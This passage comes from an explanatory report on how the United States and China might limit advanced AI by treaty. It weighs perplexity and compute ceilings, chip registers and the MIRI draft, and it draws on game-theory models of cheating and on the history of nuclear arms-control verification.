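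Perplexity does have one advantage over compute in that the score improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, even if the amount of compute stays the same. But it covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step before answering greatly increases its abilities without changing its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

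The scores are also hard to compare between developers, because they split text into tokens differently and train on different data. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal code, which it is very unlikely to share with China. A treaty would need a test text that both countries trusted and no developer had seen, because a model trained on it would score far too well. The proposed limit is also relative to people, but no point on the perplexity scale corresponds to human intelligence.

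Altman and Brockman wrote their proposal for the industry. UA.News observes that they don't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so a treaty that adopted the ceiling would have to specify both.

### A ceiling on training, and why it needs a register of chips

Compute is a cruder measure than perplexity, but developers can calculate it before they start training, and it depends on hardware that a government can count. The MIRI draft sets its main ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP.

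An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At an assumed 40% utilisation, it would do 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip 2.5 billion seconds. A thousand chips would finish in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A hundred would need about nine and a half months, and sixteen would need about five years.

A ceiling on training would be almost impossible to check by itself, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP looks like any other use of a computer and a thousand chips can complete it within a month. A register of chips would not limit training by itself, but it would make the ceiling much more effective. If every group of more than sixteen chips had to be registered, anyone training in secret on a smaller group would need years to finish such a run. At large registered sites, inspectors would also need to know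 what the chips were doing, because the Huawei data centre in Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could in principle complete the run in under nine hours.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents for this reason. They themselves estimate two years for 16 H100s, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic that runs about twice as fast. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. They expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. A cheat could also spread a thousand chips over 63 small sites and try to link them, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or have fast connections between them.

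### The MIRI draft in detail

The draft sorts training runs by size. Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data before training, and may use only techniques on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. Above 10²⁴, the draft prohibits training except for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. It also prohibits using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model.

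These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones with that much compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared site and register it, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would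 track new chips from the factory onwards.

The draft's trade rules presume approval for sales of AI chips between members and refusal for sales to anyone else. If China joined, it could expect to buy the chips that American export controls now deny it, although inspectors would monitor their use. Sales of chip-making equipment would still need the agreement of both governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to cooperate with China on safety but keep the export controls.

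The limits on research are the most unusual part. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international body would sort this research into a "controlled" category, which governments must monitor, and a "prohibited" one, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so enforcement may be more feasible than it sounds. But a ban on publishing ideas would face a serious legal challenge in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to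 stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether blocking such an article violates free speech.

The ban on better chips would also hurt China more than the United States. It would preserve Nvidia's large lead over Huawei and make China depend on foreign suppliers for as long as the treaty lasted.

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council that runs the system. A technical body would handle the daily work. Its director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the changes would last only 30 days unless the council approved them. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions. Inspections of suspected secret sites would also need the council's consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory.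 Other states could join but would have no vote on amendments. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could accept the rules without formally joining, as it has done with nuclear safeguards.

Under the draft, a country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For the United States or China, that is close to having no right to withdraw. Penalties for breaking the draft's rules go as far as military force.

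Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for these measures does not exist, and that the treaty would forgo useful technology, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could kill everyone. A reader who thinks that risk is very low will find the trade-off absurd. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A treaty that actually bound China would resolve that part of his objection. An international inspectorate has had support within the industry too. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an authority that could inspect, audit and restrict projects above some threshold of capability or compute.

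The draft mostly controls training and lets companies keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues justified this by saying that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That justification is weaker now, because METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that newer models already speed up AI research considerably. A treaty signed now might also have to control how companies use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive checks.

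The table compares the designs, roughly from lightest to strictest. Most have no treaty text, so the entries on checks and sacrifices are partly estimates.

| Design | What it regulates | How intrusive the checks must be | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Reports of accidents | Low: companies report to their own government | Secrecy about its companies' failures | Secrecy about its companies' failures |
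| Banned uses | What governments do with AI | Low, as there is little to inspect beforehand | Some military and cyber options | Some military and cyber options |
| Agreed tests, including for banned behaviours | Release and internal use of models | Medium: testers need access to unreleased models | Speed of release | Speed of release, and freedom to publish a model's weights before testing |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | High: evaluators see a company's internal work | Some of the benefit of being ahead | A fast way to catch up |
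| Pause on warning signs | Specified steps, once a sign appears | High: regular access to research and compute records | Possibly its lead, if only the country that reaches a sign must stop | Freedom to continue, if both must stop |
| Capability ceiling | How good new models may become | High: a shared test on unreleased models | Any lead beyond the limit | The chance to overtake beyond the limit |
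| MIRI draft | Training, chips and research | Very high: foreign inspectors at data centres, interviews with researchers | Its lead in AI, and most of its chip export controls on China | Progress in its own chip industry, and secrecy about its data centres |

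## Why would two rivals accept limits on AI?

Most of the designs above would require the United States and China to give up something they value, and no outside power could make either of them sign. Each government would sign only if it expected to do better under the treaty than in an open race and believed that the other had no good reason to cheat. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when both conditions could hold.

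### The temptation to cheat

Suppose that in every period, say three months, each country either restrains its AI development or races. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each country. The numbers are only an illustration.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | US 0, China 5 |
| **United States races** | US 5, China 0 | 1 each |

Both countries would rather restrain together than race together. But whatever China does, the United States gets more in that period by racing. It gets 5 instead of 3 if China restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and each gets 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who think a treaty is hopeless usually have something like it in mind.

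The result can change if the countries face the same choice over and over, because each can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. Suppose both restrain until one catches the other cheating, after which both race for good. Call the payoff for racing alone T, for restraining together R and for racing together P. If discovery takes k periods, a cheat gains T − R in each of those periods and loses R − P in every period afterwards. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next period, so that with d = 0.9 a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain now. Cheating then doesn't pay as long as:

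dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If discovery takes one period, d must be at least 0.5. If it takes four, which here means a year, d must be at least 0.84. In both cases, a government must care at least half as much about the moment of discovery as about today, so it must be more patient when inspectors are slower. Wagman makes the same point without the algebra, arguing that since perfect verification is impossible, the aim should be to make cheating detectable enough, and its consequences severe enough, that governments are better off complying.

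The only punishment considered here for breaking the limits is that the other country stops observing them too, though sanctions or threats could add to it. Having only two countries also helps, because neither can leave the effort to everyone else, as a small country can in a climate agreement.

### When the cheat keeps its lead

The formula assumes that once cheating is discovered, both sides return to a level race and each gets a payoff of 1. That may be badly wrong for AI, because a year of secret work could produce models that speed up the next year's research, and the victim might never catch up.

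Suppose the lead raises the cheat's payoff after discovery from 1 to 2. The right-hand side of the formula becomes 2/3, and with a year's delay, d must be at least 0.90. If the lead raises that payoff to 3 or more, no government is patient enough, because the cheat does at least as well after discovery as it would have done by staying honest. Above 3, patience makes cheating more attractive, since a more patient government puts a higher value on a permanent advantage.

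Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this in a more realistic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The model has two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company develops AI at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed g. If a rival sees new work only after a delay of L, a company that cheats can race at full speed unseen for that long and gain a lead of L × (1 − g). If g is one half, a year of hidden racing gives a lead worth six months of full-speed development. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap. When the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only if L is short enough.

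The delay could be long in AI because companies use models internally before releasing them, and some models, including the one behind most of the July incident, are never meant for release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Between rival governments, someone would also have to share the evaluators' findings with the other side.

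### A danger that both share

In the example so far, racing harms only the rival. Now suppose that whenever either country races, both face an expected loss of 3 per period from the risk of losing control of AI, for instance a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 30.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 each | US −3, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China −3 | −2 each |

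If China restrains, the United States now does best to restrain as well, because racing alone brings only 2. Neither country needs a threat of punishment to keep the bargain. But if China races, the United States still does slightly better by racing, at −2 instead of −3. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each country's choice depends on what it expects of the other. (If a second racer added more than 1 to the expected loss, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.)

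Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is one. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. These assumptions might lead Washington to race, but the paper argues that, if they are true, a race would also raise the risk of a war between great powers, of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy.

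The loss affects a government's choice only if the government expects it. Suppose Washington expects a loss of 3 but Beijing expects a loss of 1. By its own estimate, Beijing gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. Washington can work this out, so it races too, even though it considers the result a disaster. Mutual restraint in this example requires both governments to expect a loss of at least 2, and each must be convinced that the other does. This is hard to tell from speeches, because a government that felt no fear could claim to be afraid to slow its rival down.

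How much two rivals must fear a catastrophe before they accept limits depends on the model. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can each race or pause. Winning the race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from surveys of AI researchers. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is fairly low, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Up to about 8.9 times, a state would still race if its rival did, so the pause depends on trust. Above that, it would pause whatever its rival did.

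Anyone who accepts the 15% and takes "catastrophe" to mean human extinction is probably well past both thresholds. The main disagreement is over whether to accept the 15%. The model also assumes that one of the two states still wins, safely, after a mutual pause, so a pause appears to sacrifice less than a lasting ban would. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

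Fudenberg and Koh also find that the outcome depends on the level of danger. The effective risk has a lower cutoff of (1 − g)(α − β) and an upper cutoff of (1 − g)α, where α measures how much a company's own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress reduces them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective risk is below 0.5, companies that start level cannot sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, they may settle into either racing or restraint. Above 1, restraint can last no matter how slowly each discovers what the other is doing. Enough fear can therefore make up for poor inspection. Faster safety research also helps, because it reduces the advantage of racing over keeping pace with that research.

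Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more afraid of AI, but most of their evidence is Western: open letters, American opinion polls, Biden's 2023 executive order and the new safety institutes. For China, they cite little beyond its signature on the Bletchley Declaration.

China also may not be racing to build superintelligence at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of such a race. If Chinese leaders mainly want useful products and factory robots, they would lose little by agreeing not to build superintelligence, but much more under a treaty that also limited ordinary models, as the MIRI draft does.

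### Checks that reveal too much

Letting inspectors go anywhere at any time would expose cheating faster and so make restraint easier, but states seldom agree to it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. For a deal to work, inspectors must see enough to be fairly sure of catching a cheat, but not so much that their own government would rather use the information than keep the deal. No deal is possible if one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal.

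In their model, this trade-off is a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, two states could always reach a deal, even if cheating would quickly bring a decisive weapon. The other state would notice the cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a treaty, so it would have lost nothing by signing. This is a little too optimistic for AI, since a country whose best researchers had spent five years on other things could not restart at full speed. But the model still suggests that the permanent lead is dangerous mainly because discovering cheating takes time.

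Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid weapons work. But that office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

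Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no deal on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making bombers, and only intrusive inspection would have shown the difference. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

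The building that houses a very large data centre is, like a battleship, big, slow to build and visible from space. The work inside is more like aircraft production, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve an ordinary chatbot. Satellites might therefore be enough to verify a cap on the number of large data centres, but limits on what the chips do would require inspectors or monitoring devices inside.

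A limit can be easier to check if it covers civilian as well as military uses, but it then does more economic harm. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A cap on all large AI data centres, whatever their purpose, would be a milder version of the same tradeoff.

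Inspecting data centres would put unusually valuable secrets at risk. An inspector who copied a model's weights would leave with the model itself, whereas one who sees a missile only learns something about it. Inspections could also expose military work. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so records of what a commercial site was running could reveal what American forces were planning. China would worry about the same thing at its own sites.

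According to Coe and Vaynman, inspection is safer for a country with a free press and privately owned sites, because less there is already secret. That suggests China would find inspectors harder to accept, as the Soviet Union did for most of the Cold War. But American companies probably have more valuable model weights to lose. Each government therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, which it could also use as an excuse if it planned to cheat.

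Coe and Vaynman see two possible ways to verify compliance without exposing too much. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a country was complying, provided both sides trusted it to report honestly and keep spies out. Better sensors could also help. For a 1987 missile treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An AI equivalent would show inspectors whether a training run had exceeded the limit without exposing the weights or the task. This suggests that a treaty with strict limits depends more on whether engineers can build such a device than on whether the two governments come to trust each other.

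### The American lead

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. He is hardly neutral as Anthropic's chief executive, but his figure is consistent with Stanford HAI's finding of a very small gap in March. The United States has a much larger lead in hardware, with about seven times as much compute as China by Epoch AI's count. Companies hold back their newest models for a while, so the lead in unreleased models could be wider or narrower than Amodei's or Stanford's figure suggests.

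Holding back quickly uses up a lead of that size. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, until January. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he describes.

A narrow lead makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm. If all the teams know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by "enmity", which is 1 when a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster. At that level of enmity, the chance of disaster is 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 80% with a lead of 0.2.

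If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the overall chance of disaster is 67% at full enmity and 42% at half that level. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance at full enmity is 50%, so here knowledge does harm. Fudenberg and Koh want more openness, but the companies in their model can detect cheating and respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so news of a close rival can only frighten them into taking more risks. Openness is therefore more likely to help once there is an agreement to enforce. Before that, publishing how close the race is might speed it up.

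A narrow gap, however, seems better for reaching an agreement. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two level states will both pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A leader that would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy is willing to pause as long as its rival does, because it still expects to win. The state behind expects to lose, so it won't pause unless it thinks a catastrophe would be about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

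The diplomacy of 2026 looks almost like the reverse of the model's prediction. Washington is ahead and dislikes limits, while Beijing is behind and calls for international rules. One explanation is that American leaders see less danger than the model assumes. Another is that China has given up nothing by calling for rules, since it has not offered to stop training any AI systems. The model's assumption that a pause preserves the lead may also be wrong. Chinese companies could use the time to learn from published American work, and a US government that expected this would be right to hesitate.

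Either government may delay a treaty if it expects to negotiate from a stronger position later. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei could fall even further behind Nvidia by 2028, which gives an American official who believes this a reason to wait. A Chinese official who expects domestic chips to improve has a reason to wait too. Both could sincerely want a treaty and still put it off for years. Agreement is most likely when neither side expects to gain by waiting, and that is more likely if Chinese models stay close to American ones despite the chip shortage than if either side has a large lead.

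### Chips and other inducements

If the country that is behind in AI is harder to persuade, the United States may have to offer China something in return for limits, and the obvious offer is chips. China badly wants them, and the US government has already shown that it will negotiate over its export controls. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, in return for 15% of the revenue. Trading chips for limits on AI would serve the stated purpose of the controls better than trading chips for a share of revenue.

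The objection to giving China access to chips is that it strengthens a rival. Suppose that in the first game this access raises China's payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 4. If China loses the benefit as soon as it cheats, the right-hand side of the formula falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and with a year's delay before discovery the minimum d falls from 0.84 to 0.71. But if China keeps the chips even when it cheats, its payoffs also rise to 6 for racing alone and 2 for racing together. The right-hand side is then (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), or 0.5 again, so the United States would have strengthened a competitor without gaining any extra compliance.

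So Washington has to offer an inducement it can withdraw. Renting out chips fits this well, because Chinese companies could use them in data centres outside China and the owners could cut off access within minutes. But the US Commerce Department restricted remote access, among other restrictions, on 16 November. Selling chips in instalments would give Washington less leverage. In a fast race, old chips soon lose most of their value, so the next delivery matters more than the previous one, but a treaty that slowed the race would also keep delivered chips useful for longer.

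Beijing has its own objection to chip access that can be revoked. If China ran its AI industry on rented American chips, Washington could threaten to cut it off over Taiwan or trade, the same kind of pressure China complains about now. China might accept the arrangement if an international body decided when to suspend access, but the United States would then give up control over one of its strongest bargaining tools.

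The two countries could also agree to share the benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines or cheap access to the best permitted models, to make coming second less frightening. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the threshold for a mutual pause between evenly matched states falls from about 1.6 to 0.8. But a country with a decisive lead would have little reason to honour an old promise to share. Sharing would therefore have to begin early, while each side could still retaliate, and exclude anything that helped the other build more powerful models. The countries could easily share a cancer drug on those terms, but probably not the model that discovered it.

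## What does nuclear arms control show?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to binding limits on their nuclear arsenals even though, for most of the Cold War, each kept thousands of warheads ready to fire at the other. Their treaties are the best evidence that two rivals can limit the weapons they value most. But the first limits came 26 years after the first proposal, and the last remaining limits expired in February 2026.

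### The Baruch Plan

The first proposal for controlling nuclear weapons came within a year of Hiroshima. An American committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, looked for a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. In its report, quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, the committee saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and policing. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess at the owners' intentions. The committee therefore proposed that an international authority run the dangerous plants itself. Any country that ran one on its own would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee also wanted the authority to be at the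 forefront of the science, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it harsher. In the version he put forward on 14 June 1946, punishment for violations would be automatic and no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet Union would have to admit foreign inspectors and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their bombs for an unknown number of years. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with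 the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

Moscow did not reject inspection altogether, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification in principle. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew Truman would not give up the American one either, so a fairer order of steps might not have saved the plan.

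The order of steps would still matter for AI. If Washington asked China to open its data centres while American companies kept their lead in chips and unreleased models, Beijing could object much as Moscow did. The MIRI draft avoids this by having both countries register their chips within the same 120 days. Stalin's files also give some reason for caution about China's calls for international rules, because a government that is behind can publicly support bans and inspections while working as fast as it can to catch up.

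### Limits that each side could check from a distance

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments into setting up an emergency hotline in 1963. The United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 so that Moscow would not misread its intentions. According to an essay on AI in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks, the two countries built on the hotline in 1987 by agreeing to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals, and the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. The hotline came first partly because it limited nobody's weapons and needed no inspectors. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents is a similar measure and could be useful for decades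 even if no limits follow.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which the other side could detect from far away. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. It eventually lowered its demand to seven visits a year, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, and both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

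Sensors have since improved a great deal. A network of about 300 stations, built to monitor a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the US Senate rejected it.

Satellites then made it possible to verify arms limits without inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, records that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the SALT I talks because it feared espionage. The two agreements of 1972 therefore relied entirely on national technical means, a state's own satellites, radar and other remote sensors. The first froze the number of missile launchers for five years. On land this meant 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept the lower number because it was ahead in bombers and in warheads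 per missile. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each side only two missile defence sites, later reduced to one, with 100 interceptors per site.

Silos and large radars are hard to hide from a satellite. When the Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the ABM Treaty did not allow, the Americans spotted it in 1983, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation. But satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT I froze the number of missile launchers without limiting warheads. Both countries responded by fitting missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on the number of large AI data centres would have the same weakness, because their owners could fill them with more and better chips.

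### Inspectors on the ground

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was the first of these agreements to let each side inspect the other's missile bases. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, under each other's inspection. A complete ban is easier to verify than a ceiling because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. According to Baker, maintaining or improving such missiles would also have required flight tests at the banned ranges, which radar could detect.

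The Soviet Union had only one plant where a banned missile might leave disguised as a permitted one, and American monitors lived beside it for years. Up to 30 of them watched the fence and, without entering the plant, checked everything that came out and was large enough to hold a missile. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Utah.

START, signed in 1991, brought inspections to the long-range missiles that both countries cared about most, and New START continued them from 2011. Under both treaties, each side gave the other a list of the missiles and bombers at each of its bases and kept it up to date. Inspectors then picked a base at short notice and counted the weapons there. Such a list is much harder to fake than a national total, because a visit to a single base can expose a lie. Under New START, the hosts opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so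 inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors went only to declared sites, and each side relied on satellites and spies to find secret ones.

| Agreement | Main limits | How each side checked the other | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Remote sensors | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers on land: 1,054 American, about 1,600 Soviet; separate caps for submarines | National technical means | Five-year term ran out in 1977 |
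| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one, with 100 interceptors per site | National technical means | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Data exchange, inspections, resident monitors | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | As for INF, plus data from missile tests | Expired in 2009 |
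| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in total | 18 inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year | Expired in 2026 |

The verification systems for INF, START and New START have a good record. Baker finds only one allegation of a serious secret violation across the three treaties, and it is not widely believed that either side tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. But this is partly because the negotiators limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which inspectors could count, and left out warheads in storage and research on new designs.

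They also didn't need to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the United States on INF, said in 1988 that verification was effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Fifty extra warheads on one side hardly mattered when the other had thousands. That standard would be much harder to meet for AI if a few months of secret work could produce a lead that kept growing.

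### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

The one serious allegation led to the end of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. American intelligence officials later explained that Russia had flown it to long ranges from a fixed launcher and to short ranges from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test under some conditions, but the two together let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied the accusation. The United States withdrew in August 2019, after five years of argument. American officials had also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

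Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough in this case. Washington had the evidence but then failed to get Moscow to comply.

New START broke down more gradually. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), he said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were openly seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia still promised to respect the treaty's limits and seems to have mostly done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official American finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for parts of 2024.

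In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia then said it would respect the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The American government wanted a broader agreement that also covered Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. The American official responsible for arms control told a conference in Geneva that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate" (quoted by RFE/RL).

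A third country's growth therefore helped undo both treaties. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be less vulnerable to this at first, because other countries have so little AI compute. Over twenty years that could change, particularly if American and Chinese developers were not advancing.

### China's refusal

China has rejected three-way limits since Trump first proposed them in 2019, mainly because its arsenal is much smaller. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* gives estimates for January 2026 of about 620 warheads for China, 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. Beijing says that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut theirs first. In Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'*, a foreign ministry spokesman adds that China's nuclear policies are completely different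 because it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. China would prefer an agreement among the nuclear powers on that promise, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). It also objects to Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, which could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Another likely reason, which Chinese officials stress less often, is that inspections would hurt China more than the United States, because a small arsenal is safer when nobody knows exactly where it is.

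China had about 200 warheads in 2020, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that it could have more than 1,000 by 2035. China would still be well behind the United States and Russia, but the argument that its arsenal is too small to matter weakens as the arsenal grows.

Other disputes have interrupted even informal contacts. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An analysis in Responsible Statecraft, as summarised by the news site Lebanon24, describes China's willingness to discuss this in a dedicated group of three as new. Their declaration set no date or agenda and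 did not mention limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls it "useful but woefully insufficient" and notes that the same three countries have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results on arms control.

The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China, and its lead in AI compute is almost as large. If Beijing judges AI strength by chips, it can repeat its nuclear argument that the country with the most should cut first. But China is nearly equal to the United States in the quality of its models. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its arsenal only after it had roughly caught up, which suggests that China would accept an equal ceiling on models more easily than a freeze on each country's current number of chips.

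### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

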